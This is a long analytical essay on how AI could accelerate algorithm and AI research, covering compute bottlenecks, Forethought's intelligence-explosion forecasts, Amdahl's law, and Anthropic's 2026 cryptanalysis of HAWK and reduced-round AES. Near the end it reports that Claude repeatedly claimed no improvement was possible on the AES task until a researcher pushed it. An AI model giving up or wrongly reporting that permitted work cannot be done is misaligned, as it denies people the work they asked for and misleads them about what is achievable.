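Scale-dependent inventions are less useful to someone with few computers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have made very small training runs only 20 times more efficient, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to better hardware. Companies with the largest training runs became thousands of times more efficient using the same published ideas.

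An inventor without enough computing power for large tests may fail to recognise a good idea. Suppose a new design needs three times as much computation as the old one in the smallest test, but this ratio halves with every tenfold increase in scale. An inventor who could run only the smallest test would reject the new design, even though it would need 25% less computation than the old one at 100 times that scale and about 95% less at a million times.

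DeepSeek achieved a lot with far less computing power than its American rivals, though it had far more than a university group. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Josephson attributes the difference to better algorithms but notes that the most important ones work best at scale.

Scale-dependence also changes how many years of human progress a given gain represents. At the threefold yearly improvement often assumed for AI training, a tenfold gain equals 2.1 years of human progress. But that rate includes gains that came from building larger models. For small models, Gundlach and colleagues give a factor of 76 over the eleven years to 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, an AI that found a tenfold improvement without needing larger training runs would be nearly six years ahead.

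### Combining thinking with computing power

Economists use a production function to describe how two inputs combine. Let L be the amount of thinking that goes into research, K the computing power for experiments, and Y the pace of progress, with all three equal to 1 today. If the inputs have equal weights,

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The number ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually state this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

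At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (½/K + ½/L).

This describes a project that takes six months of thinking followed by six months of experiments. Thinking a thousand times faster eliminates nearly all of the thinking time but none of the experiment time, so research goes about twice as fast. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes Y = √(K × L), and a thousand times more thinking makes research about 32 times faster. The table shows the pace of progress when computing power stays fixed.

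| Elasticity | 10 times more thinking | 1,000 times more | A million times more | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 270 | 250,000 | None |

The elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power makes only a modest difference to the forecast if thinking increases tenfold, but it matters more than almost anything else if thinking increases a millionfold. If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power always limits progress, however intelligent the researchers are.

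The speedup also depends on the relative weights of compute and thinking. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on compute. With that weight and an elasticity of 1, progress grows only as the cube root of thinking, so a thousand times more thinking speeds it up 10-fold, compared with 32-fold if the weights were equal.

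Cunningham and colleagues apply similar arithmetic to the parts of a training method. AI will probably make the fastest progress on parts that are easy to test, such as code that runs a model efficiently, and improve the design of the network more slowly. If each part accounts for half of the cost, making one a thousand times cheaper only roughly halves the total. Rapid progress would then stall until AI also became good at improving the other part.

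Many forecasts, including Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, hold computing power fixed to isolate the effect of better software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiments out of its model but acknowledges that they could hold back progress. In practice, companies keep buying chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. In the production model, the limit rises in proportion to the computing power available for experiments, so quadrupling that computing power would raise a limit from 2 to 8.

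### Why estimates of the elasticity disagree

Economists have measured the elasticity of substitution between workers and equipment in other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which would limit AI progress to about six times its present pace if it also held for AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the range of such estimates at roughly 0.45 to 0.87, with corresponding limits between 2 and 100 times the present pace.

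Forethought thinks the true figure for AI research is higher, most likely between 0.83 and 1. Most of the industrial estimates cover short periods, when a factory can't reorganise around a sudden surplus of workers. They often come from data in which the ratio of labour to equipment varied only about twofold, whereas AI could increase thinking by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. These are good reasons to distrust the low estimates, but they don't show that the true figure is high. Forethought bases its higher figure on its judgement that a limit below 10 is implausible, because unlimited brilliant researchers could improve every piece of code, design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early.

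Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity, σ, directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They reasoned that if wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs will increase its computing power per researcher by σ per cent. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

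Two estimates of how easily thinking can replace computing power gave opposite answers. The elasticity of substitution was 2.58 when based on raw computing power, which would mean that thinking could replace it easily. It was −0.10 after accounting for the fact that experiments have to grow with the largest models. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

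The results differ because the price of computing fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies bought far more computing power per researcher, as they would if the two were good substitutes. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, as they would if researchers couldn't replace those experiments.

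The data aren't enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in their data. Once they control for training computation, the second estimate depends entirely on changes in the number of employees, and those counts include people who do no research. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

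Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also suggest testing how often methods that work in small models carry over to large ones. The most informative version of this test would need a training run as large as the biggest commercial ones, which only a few companies could afford. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask those companies to publish how much computing power they use for each kind of experiment.

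### Cheaper experiments

Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If training becomes ten times more efficient, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments on models of a given ability. If running models also becomes ten times more efficient, the chips can run ten times as many AI researchers. In the production model, multiplying both inputs by ten multiplies progress by ten at any elasticity, so the limit disappears.

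This reply works well when the goal is to reach a fixed level of ability with less computing power, but it is weaker when the goal is to build the most capable model possible. A company that can train more efficiently will usually train a better model with the same chips, so tests close to that model's size still take as much computing power as before.

Forethought answers that progress didn't slow over the past decade, even though the world could run fewer such tests as the largest models grew faster than the supply of computing power. Josephson replies that the "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of top chips, which may be enough to reveal a scale-dependent idea. Results from Gundlach and colleagues weaken Forethought's answer further. If measured efficiency improved mainly because models grew, it would have kept rising even if researchers ran too few large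 experiments to find new ideas.

### Fewer wasted experiments

An inventor with better research judgement would need fewer experiments for each discovery. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, calculates how much this could help. In his model, a researcher deliberately picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a share r of all hypotheses is productive, the chance of testing a productive one is

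β + (1 − β)r.

A researcher with better judgement (β = 0.9) finds productive hypotheses up to nine times as fast as one with worse judgement (β = 0.1) when such hypotheses are very rare, but the advantage nearly disappears when they are common, because random choices also succeed. In simulations the speedup ranged from 1.8 to 8.9. Better judgement did not shorten the tests themselves, so even a researcher who always chose perfectly needed about 95 times as long to finish when each test took 100 times as long.

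Luuk assumes that intelligence cannot shorten a test, so the simulations don't show that it can't. A good researcher can often stop a failing experiment early, learn more from each result, or run a smaller experiment instead. The nine-fold limit applies only to choosing among existing ideas, not to thinking of better ones.

### Extrapolating from small models

If researchers could predict the results of large experiments from small ones, they would need far fewer large ones. They could run a thousand times as many tests on the same computing budget if each test were a thousandth of full size. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the elasticity, so it doesn't remove the eventual limit. To avoid that limit, an AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

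The Kaplan scaling laws show how extrapolation can go wrong. Researchers derived them from models that were too small, left some parameters out of the count, and used the same warm-up period (the opening phase of training) for models of every size. Companies that followed the resulting advice wasted computation for about two years. Only the use of small models came directly from a lack of computing power. A more careful inventor might have avoided the other two problems with the same computers.

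The comparison of the LSTM and the Transformer is more encouraging, because the Transformer's steeper improvement was already visible in models with at most 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues could see it because they trained models of many sizes. If their extrapolation is reliable, an inventor could identify a similar breakthrough without a single large training run. Their evidence that two changes produced most of the gains depends on the same extrapolation. Finding such a method takes much less computing power than using it, since the inventor would still need a large computer to get the 352-fold saving.

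## How far AI software could improve before it reaches its limits

An AI would eventually run out of improvements to find, however quickly it could test its ideas. Nobody has proved a lower bound on the computation that intelligence needs, or even defined intelligence precisely enough to try. Researchers instead use the human brain as a starting point for estimating how much AI software could improve. They count as software everything that improves an AI apart from more computing power, including training algorithms and data.

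### Catching up with the brain

The computation a person uses to become an expert is an upper bound on the minimum needed to produce one. Forethought uses a common estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations while learning over a lifetime. It assumes that developers will need 10²⁸ operations to train the first AI that can do all the work of AI researchers. Training that AI would therefore be 10,000 times, or four orders of magnitude, less efficient than human learning. Both numbers are very uncertain, so Forethought gives a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

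The figure for the brain leaves out the evolution that shaped how people learn, much as the figure for DistilBERT leaves out the training of the larger model. Forethought estimates that the genome can hold only about a billion bits, so whatever evolution passes on must be compact. Developers would still have to discover that information or find a substitute.

### Going beyond the brain

Forethought then lists ways in which software could learn more efficiently than a brain does, and gives each a range.

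| Source of further improvement | Gain factor |
|---|---|
| More data for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the advantages that make some people more able than others | 3 to 10 |
| Better ways of learning than evolution found | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 |

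The widest range concerns data. The Chinchilla study implies that a language model should be trained on about 20 pieces of data per parameter. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the adjustable connections between nerve cells, but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second. Under the Chinchilla rule, the best use of the same computation would be a network 1,400 times smaller trained on 1,400 times as much data, which a person would need about 42,000 years to take in. The researcher Tamay Besiroglu extrapolated the Chinchilla results and found that a network with the right ratio of data to parameters could match the brain with about 30,000 times less computation. Nobody knows whether a rule for language models applies to brains, so the range starts as low as 10.

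The other gains are less well supported. A human AI researcher spends at most eight hours a day learning about AI, so an AI that studied nothing else could save a factor of at least three. Signals take time to cross the brain, and each synapse adjusts only to nearby activity, while a training program can adjust every part of a network at once. Forethought admits it is hard to say how much this matters.

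Multiplying all the low figures gives a gain of about 7,000, and multiplying all the high ones gives about 90 trillion, or 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought suspects it has counted some gains twice, so it lowers the top of the range to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 needed to catch up with the brain gives 6 to 16. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published five months earlier, started from an AI trained with 10²⁹ operations and arrived at about 12 orders of magnitude, with 5 to reach the brain's efficiency and 7 beyond it, though its summary gives the total as 13.

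None of these steps comes from interviews. Apart from the calculation about data, the gains beyond the brain are Forethought's own guesses.

The range describes how much better an AI could become on the same training budget. Developers might not be able to cut the budget by the same factor without making the AI worse, since no software could make a pocket calculator perform like an expert.

### Much less room, or much more

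If the brain is already close to the best possible learner, most of this room for improvement disappears, leaving little more than the first gap of two to six orders of magnitude. Chollet's comparison of intelligence to a nearly perfect ball supports that view, but it concerns how efficiently a mind turns information into skill. A brain could learn as much as possible from every experience and still use far more computation than it needs. The argument about data suggests that the brain does use more than it needs, because a short life gives such a large network little to learn from. A better argument for Chollet's side is that evolution developed the brain's structure and its way of learning together, whereas programmers have to work with existing chips.

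Past gains also give reason for caution. The largest that Forethought could cite was about a hundredfold, in training a model as good as GPT-2, and the more recent figure of 700-fold is still less than three orders of magnitude. Some parts of the software also have little room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues note that code already using half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Erdil and Barnett, two sceptics whom Forethought cites, doubt that AI-driven progress in software would stay explosive for more than one order of magnitude.

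Forethought's figures also support a wider range than the one it chose. The low end would be 2 orders of magnitude if it left out all gains beyond the brain, and the high end would be 20 if it didn't reduce the total for double counting. The list of gains may also be incomplete, or include some that no single system could combine. A range of 2 to 20 means little more than that AI software could improve at least a hundredfold, and possibly by an astronomical amount.

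### How improvements feed back into research

How quickly AI software could reach its limits depends on a feedback loop. Once AI does all the research, better software also means more or better AI researchers, which improve the software further, but the remaining improvements get harder to find.

Forethought describes the balance between these effects with a returns parameter, r. It is the number of times software doubles when the total thinking that has gone into it doubles. A doubling of software means any improvement that helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. If one doubling of software takes a certain time, the next takes

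2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long. Here p is Forethought's exponent for extra copies of an AI, with its middle value of 0.3, so doubling the AI workforce makes research 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as fast.

If r is 2.4, then after software doubles, the larger workforce makes research 1.23 times as fast, but improvements become 2^(0.3/2.4), or 1.09, times as hard to find. Progress is therefore 1.13 times as fast as before. If r is 0.6, improvements become 1.41 times as hard to find, which outweighs the larger workforce, so progress slows. If r is 1, the two effects cancel.

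The table shows the first three rounds and the tenth. Forethought assumes that AI software has recently doubled every three months and that full automation would at first make progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes 11.4 days.

| Returns parameter r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 11.4 days | 13.1 days | 15.1 days | 40 days |
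| 1.2 | 11.4 days | 11.0 days | 10.6 days | 8.4 days |
| 2.4 | 11.4 days | 10.1 days | 9.0 days | 3.8 days |

If r stayed at 1.2 forever, the doublings would shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into eleven months. To avoid this, Forethought lowers r by the same amount after each doubling, so that it reaches zero when software reaches its limit. An r that starts at 1.2 would fall below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, counted in doublings. With 11 orders of magnitude of headroom, the middle of Forethought's range, progress would speed up until software was about 70 times better, then continue more and more slowly. Forethought acknowledges that the steady decline is an assumption, and that r could fall much sooner or barely change until the limit is very close.

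*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that the time each cycle of the loop takes limits the speed of improvement. Growth can approach infinity by a fixed date only if this time shrinks towards zero. Forethought says that training a new top model takes about three months. At the starting speed in the table, software would double eight times before such a model was ready, so the AI researchers would not benefit from each doubling straight away. Developers could add some improvements to existing models much sooner. Forethought also tested what would happen if developers used part of each gain to shorten training, and its forecast hardly changed.

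### Where the value of r comes from

Forethought's middle estimate for r is 1.2. It starts from the best historical data, on image recognition, and then adjusts the figure five times.

| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Gains in training efficiency for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after training | 4 |
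| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger computers that make new methods possible | 1.7 |
| Earlier AI systems will already have found some of the easier improvements | 1.2 |

The final figure depends more on the adjustments than on the data. For instance, the second row doubles the estimate as a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. With a factor of 1.7, the final figure would be about 1.0, the threshold between speeding up and slowing down.

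Forethought allows for this by using a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. This gives about a 58 per cent chance that the value is above 1, so Forethought estimates that progress would probably accelerate at first. That probability follows from the width of the range, and no experiment supports it directly. Epoch AI's estimates for several fields of AI, which Forethought also cites, run from 0.8 to 3.5.

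### The forecast

Forethought ran its model many times with values drawn from these ranges. In about 60 per cent of the runs, AI made more than three years of progress within one year, and in about 20 per cent it made more than ten. A year of progress here is the amount AI recently gained in a year from software and computing power combined. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

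The forecast assumes that AI has already replaced every researcher at a company and that nobody pauses to check safety or legal risks. It also holds computing power constant, which makes it cautious. Forethought assumes an elasticity of 1 between thinking and computing power, so a shortage of experiments never stops progress entirely. It attributes half of recent progress to software, so three years of overall progress require six years' worth of software progress.

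Only the forecast's initial speed-up relies on interviews and surveys. Five AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if 30 equally able AI systems, thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each human researcher. Their direct estimates implied a tenfold speed-up in software progress, while their separate estimates for each source of the speed-up implied a 28-fold one. *AI 2027*, another forecast, put the speed-up at 21-fold, drawing on interviews about how much researchers would slow down with less computing power. Forethought chose a lower figure, with a middle value of 8 and a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the gains.

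This speed-up accounts for most of the headline forecast. The last column shows the probabilities if the speed-up stayed constant, with no further feedback, until software reached its limit.

| Outcome | Forethought's model | Constant speed-up, no further feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Three years of progress within a year | 57% | 60% |
| Ten years within a year | 18% | 10% |
| Three years within four months | 41% | 21% |
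| Ten years within four months | 12% | 0% |

The feedback loop affects the chance of more extreme outcomes, but it barely changes the chance of three years of progress within one year, because the runs that speed up and the runs that slow down roughly balance. Someone confident that r is below 1 should therefore expect less progress than the headline forecast. For example, with r at 0.6 and an initial speed-up of 8, AI would make at most about 1.6 years of progress in the first year. A smaller initial speed-up would also lower the forecast.

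Three years of progress at the recent rate would increase effective compute a thousandfold, so it couldn't happen through software alone if software could improve only a hundredfold before reaching its limit. Forethought thinks ten years of progress could happen in one only if the limit were more than ten orders of magnitude away and the returns stayed high almost until software reached it. When Forethought modelled automation as a gradual process over five years, the estimated chance of this happening rose to 32 per cent, probably because that version of the model starts with higher returns and more room to improve.

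### Is the feedback strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues (whose paper appeared in September 2026) start from today's AI research, in which people still do much of the work. They ask whether AI's contribution could keep progress accelerating even if companies added no more staff or computing power. Their test multiplies three quantities:

- The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, so this is 1.
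- The extra research effort that results from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score.
- The rise in that index as algorithms become more efficient. They use 6.5 points for each factor of 2.718, which is about 4.5 points for each doubling.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. Each point on the index must therefore make research at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. The product is then about 0.6, so doubling the efficiency of the algorithms makes research about 1.5 times as productive, but research would have to become twice as productive to make up for the growing difficulty.

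They also find that the feedback is getting stronger. For example, engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, but other reports also show productivity rising.

The conclusion that feedback is too weak depends heavily on how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient. If they become ten times more efficient each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the threshold falls from 15 per cent to about 7, and today's 9 per cent would already be enough. A faster rise in research effort would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for its own coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

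A second method in the same paper gives a different result. It calculates the productivity gain from how many extra copies of an AI one index point is worth and the share of a company's research spending that goes on running AI. Old estimates put the value of one point at about 15 to 30 per cent more copies. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, running AI would then have to account for between half and all of research spending. Even today's 9 per cent would require a share of 30 to 60 per cent, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true share is still low, so at least one of these estimates must be far off.

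Two of the economists call the calculation "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The product of 0.6 is consistent with Forethought's r of 1.2 because the two describe different stages of automation. The product can rise as AI takes over more of the research, even if improvements keep getting harder to find.

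### Naam's criticism

Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, no longer relies on problems being computationally hard to argue against rapid self-improvement. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises the case in four arguments: AI can so far automate only short pieces of research; each increase in AI's ability should speed up research by less than the one before; faster progress will need exponentially more computing power and money; and the pace of AI progress shows no sign of increasing.

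The first argument fits the low product that Cunningham and colleagues found, but it describes the present and can't show what would happen after full automation. The second isn't enough by itself, because Forethought's model already includes diminishing returns. In its middle case, each doubling of software makes further improvements 1.19 times as hard to find, and progress still speeds up at first. Naam would have to show that returns diminish quickly enough to keep r below 1. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas come closer to doing so. They find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and conclude from their own model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the opposite for a while, because he thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where persistent AI systems found many easy results that people had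 missed.

Naam's argument about resources is stronger, because better software can't produce the chips that large experiments need. If thinking is a poor substitute for those experiments, progress could level off long before the software reaches its limit.

The evidence on the current pace is disputed. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's progress accelerated in late 2025 and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check these claims, because METR used unpublished data and Anthropic's own measure of ability.

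Even if Naam is right that progress hasn't accelerated, the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a single number to compare the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research, much like the reproduction number of an epidemic. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI, and below 1 its effect fades. An AI developer can pass this threshold before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be very fast below it, for example when a company hires more researchers. To find out whether a company has passed the threshold, researchers would need to measure how much each generation of AI helps build the next.

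## When a better algorithm makes a practical difference

An algorithm usually does only part of a job, so a better one speeds up only that part. Suppose a delivery company needs 100 minutes to prepare each day's plan, and calculating the routes takes 10 of them. Even an algorithm that found the routes instantly would only cut the total to 90 minutes, making the planning 1.11 times as fast.

### A step's share of the task

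If a step takes a share s of the original time and a new algorithm makes that step g times faster, the whole task becomes

1 / (1 − s + s/g)

times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The table shows the speed-up of the whole task.

| Share of the time the step takes | Step 2 times faster | Step 10 times faster | Step takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
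| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

When a step takes 10 per cent of a task's time, making it ten times faster saves nearly all the time that could be saved, so an inventor who made it a thousand times faster would add almost nothing. A larger step also matters less as it gets faster. If a step takes 90 of a task's 100 minutes, a tenfold speedup cuts the task to 19 minutes, of which the step takes 9. A second tenfold speedup of the step then makes the whole task only 1.7 times faster.

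AlphaEvolve achieved a 23 per cent speed-up of a kernel that Google uses to train Gemini, but this cut Gemini's training time by only 1 per cent. The kernel must therefore have taken about 5 per cent of the training time. Even a kernel that took no time would have made training just 1.06 times as fast.

Amdahl's law assumes that the task stays the same, but people often use a faster algorithm to do something new. A planner who can calculate routes in a second can redo them whenever a van breaks down. Doing so may be worth far more to the company than saving ten minutes each morning.

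### A chain of research tasks

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) extends this reasoning to research. In its model, people do some of the tasks in a project and machines do the others, and a laboratory divides its budget among the tasks to make the fastest progress. A parameter θ determines how strongly the slow tasks hold back the rest. At θ = −1, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the tasks combine as in Amdahl's law, where the times of successive steps add up.

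About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If machines became infinitely good at everything they now do, while people kept their own tasks, research would become 2.25 times as fast, assuming θ = −1. Removing the machine steps shortens the project to two thirds of its length, a speed-up of 1.5 times. The laboratory can then spend the money it saved on the remaining steps, which speeds them up by another factor of 1.5. By the same arithmetic, a perfect algorithm for a step that takes 10 per cent of the budget would make research 1.23 times as fast.

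Much of the non-labour spending pays for microscopes, buildings and materials, which a cleverer AI doesn't replace. If AI did half of the non-labour tasks, infinite ability at them would speed up research by a factor of only 1.44.

AI helps far more when it also takes over tasks from people. The table shows the upper limit on the speed-up in Jones's model with θ = −1 if machines are infinitely good at every task they do.

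| Share of people's present research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up of research |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 80% | 56 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

A tenfold acceleration therefore requires AI to take over roughly half of the tasks people do now, however good it is at the others. Automating more tasks without improving the machines also adds little speed. If machines did half of all tasks at the start and took over the rest without improving, research would again be only 2.25 times as fast.

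The limits depend heavily on θ. Jones uses −1, the estimate for the median field in a study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. That study measured how output varied with the people on a team, so applying it to machines is a big assumption. Jones also points out that his computer can invert one of the large matrices economists use in a minute, while doing it by hand would take him a lifetime, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. The example is persuasive about bottlenecks, though nobody knows how slowly economics would have advanced without computers.

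The model assumes that extra money always speeds up the remaining tasks, so it can overstate the benefit of a better algorithm. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years on any budget. The model may also understate the benefit, because researchers can rearrange the chain of tasks. If a calculation becomes cheap enough to replace an experiment, the experiment's share of the work falls too.

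Jones expects the largest gains in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, and modest gains in drug development. Inventing algorithms for exact problems is like mathematics in this respect, but many of the people who use those algorithms work in fields like drug development. AI could therefore be vastly better than people at inventing algorithms and still make little difference to the people who use them.

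Small accelerations still add up if they last. Jones calculates that if productivity grew by 2.6 per cent a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's, compared with about 15 times at the old rate of 1.8 per cent.

### How long a lead lasts

Publishing an algorithm gives it to everyone, because a competitor needs only the text and a programmer to implement it. When DeepMind's sorting routines went into a standard C++ library, Google's rivals got the same speed-up as Google.

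A company can keep an algorithm secret, but others may find it independently. Suppose a rival has a 10 per cent chance each month of doing so. After a year, the chance that the rival still lacks it is 28 per cent. With five such rivals working separately, the chance that all of them still lack it is about 0.2 per cent.

Two announcements from 2026 suggest that rediscovery can be quick. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI dates its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to 16 October and announced it ten days later. The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that Anthropic announced the same result. Both companies were probably testing their models on the field's most famous problems, so a company with an obscure engineering problem might keep its lead longer.

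In the other case, Anthropic's Claude found a weakness in HAWK, an experimental scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that a person reached similar results later the same week. Daan van Gent, one of the researchers who had been working on an attack, thinks only one modest step had been missing. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company had told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, more than a month before publishing it. Knowing that an attack exists also makes it easier to find. For both reasons, a week is not a reliable estimate of Anthropic's lead.

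AI models give a rough measure of how fast a lead disappears. In 2026 the best models that anyone could download were about four months behind the best closed ones. If an algorithm's lead also lasted four months, it would amount to a factor of 1.4 in a field that improves threefold a year, and 1.03 in one that improves by 10 per cent a year. A company that used a secret algorithm to cut its computing costs by a fifth would save about 7 per cent of one year's bill before its rivals caught up. It would gain more if it used those months to find the next improvement, as an AI company might.

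The four-month lag is an imperfect guide, partly because models depend on chips and data as well as on algorithms. Developers of open models can also train on the output of closed ones and match their performance without discovering how their makers achieved it, so an algorithm could stay secret after the lead in performance is gone. The true lag may also be longer than the measured one, because the count starts when a company releases a model, and companies use their best models internally before that.

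### When a small gain decides everything

Some gains have almost no practical value until they reach a certain size. A forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless if it takes 30 hours to calculate. An algorithm 1.5 times as fast finishes in 20 hours, which leaves time to act on the forecast. Similarly, new solvers could handle the 149 optimisation problems that no old solver could finish in a day.

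Ciphers have the sharpest threshold. A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and its designers make the key long enough that the best known attack would take impossibly long. Metz puts the time at many trillions of years for 2048-bit RSA, which protects online banking, in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*. An algorithm a million times faster would cut a trillion-year attack to a million years, which still puts nobody's messages at risk, but making it another ten million times faster would cut the time to about five weeks.

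Nobody has broken 2048-bit RSA. Chris Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, told Metz that an attack that could run on existing machines would be "very, very serious".

An attacker's advantage could last much longer than four months, because replacing a cipher is slow. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* gives the timetable for American government agencies, which are already moving to ciphers meant to withstand quantum computers. They have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, until the end of 2031 to change those systems' signatures, and until 2035 for the rest. Someone with a working attack could use it for years against systems that hadn't switched, even after the attack became public. Attackers can also record encrypted messages today and read them once an attack exists, and changing the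 cipher later would not protect those messages.

### What Claude found in July 2026

Anthropic published two results on 28 July, both obtained with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. They were the attack on HAWK, then a candidate for an American government standard, and a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affects any system in use.

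The HAWK attack roughly halves the effective length of the key. For a small version of HAWK, it cuts the estimated work of finding the key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million, and runs in hours. Full-size keys are still impractical to break, and doubling their length would restore the intended security. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, which longer keys would remove. The attack exposed no one's messages, but it ended HAWK's candidacy. The Hacker News' *claude ai just cracked post quantum* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July.

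The AES attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best but has no practical effect. It applies to a version with 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds of scrambling, and it requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. At a billion billion messages a second, that would take 1.3 million years.

Each result cost about $100,000 in model use. HAWK had withstood two years of expert review, and the result on it took about 60 hours of work. The researcher who supervised that search was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography and mostly helped with organisation. For AES, Claude worked largely alone for about a week, but at first it kept responding that no improvement was possible. A researcher had to tell it repeatedly to aim for something worth publishing. Two researchers then spent nearly a month checking the AES result, and the $100,000 doesn't include their time.

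Outside experts judged the two results very differently. In Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green calls the HAWK attack very meaningful because the scheme had a real chance of becoming a standard. He notes that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. He considers the AES result a modest improvement on work from 2013, and he isn't sure how much of the speed-up is real because nobody can run the attack. *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes the results as early but worth watching.

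HAWK's designers were also impressed, but had reservations. Léo Ducas pointed out that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that the last step is often easier than finding the right direction. His account fits a pattern in other machine results, where the AI completes work that people had almost finished.

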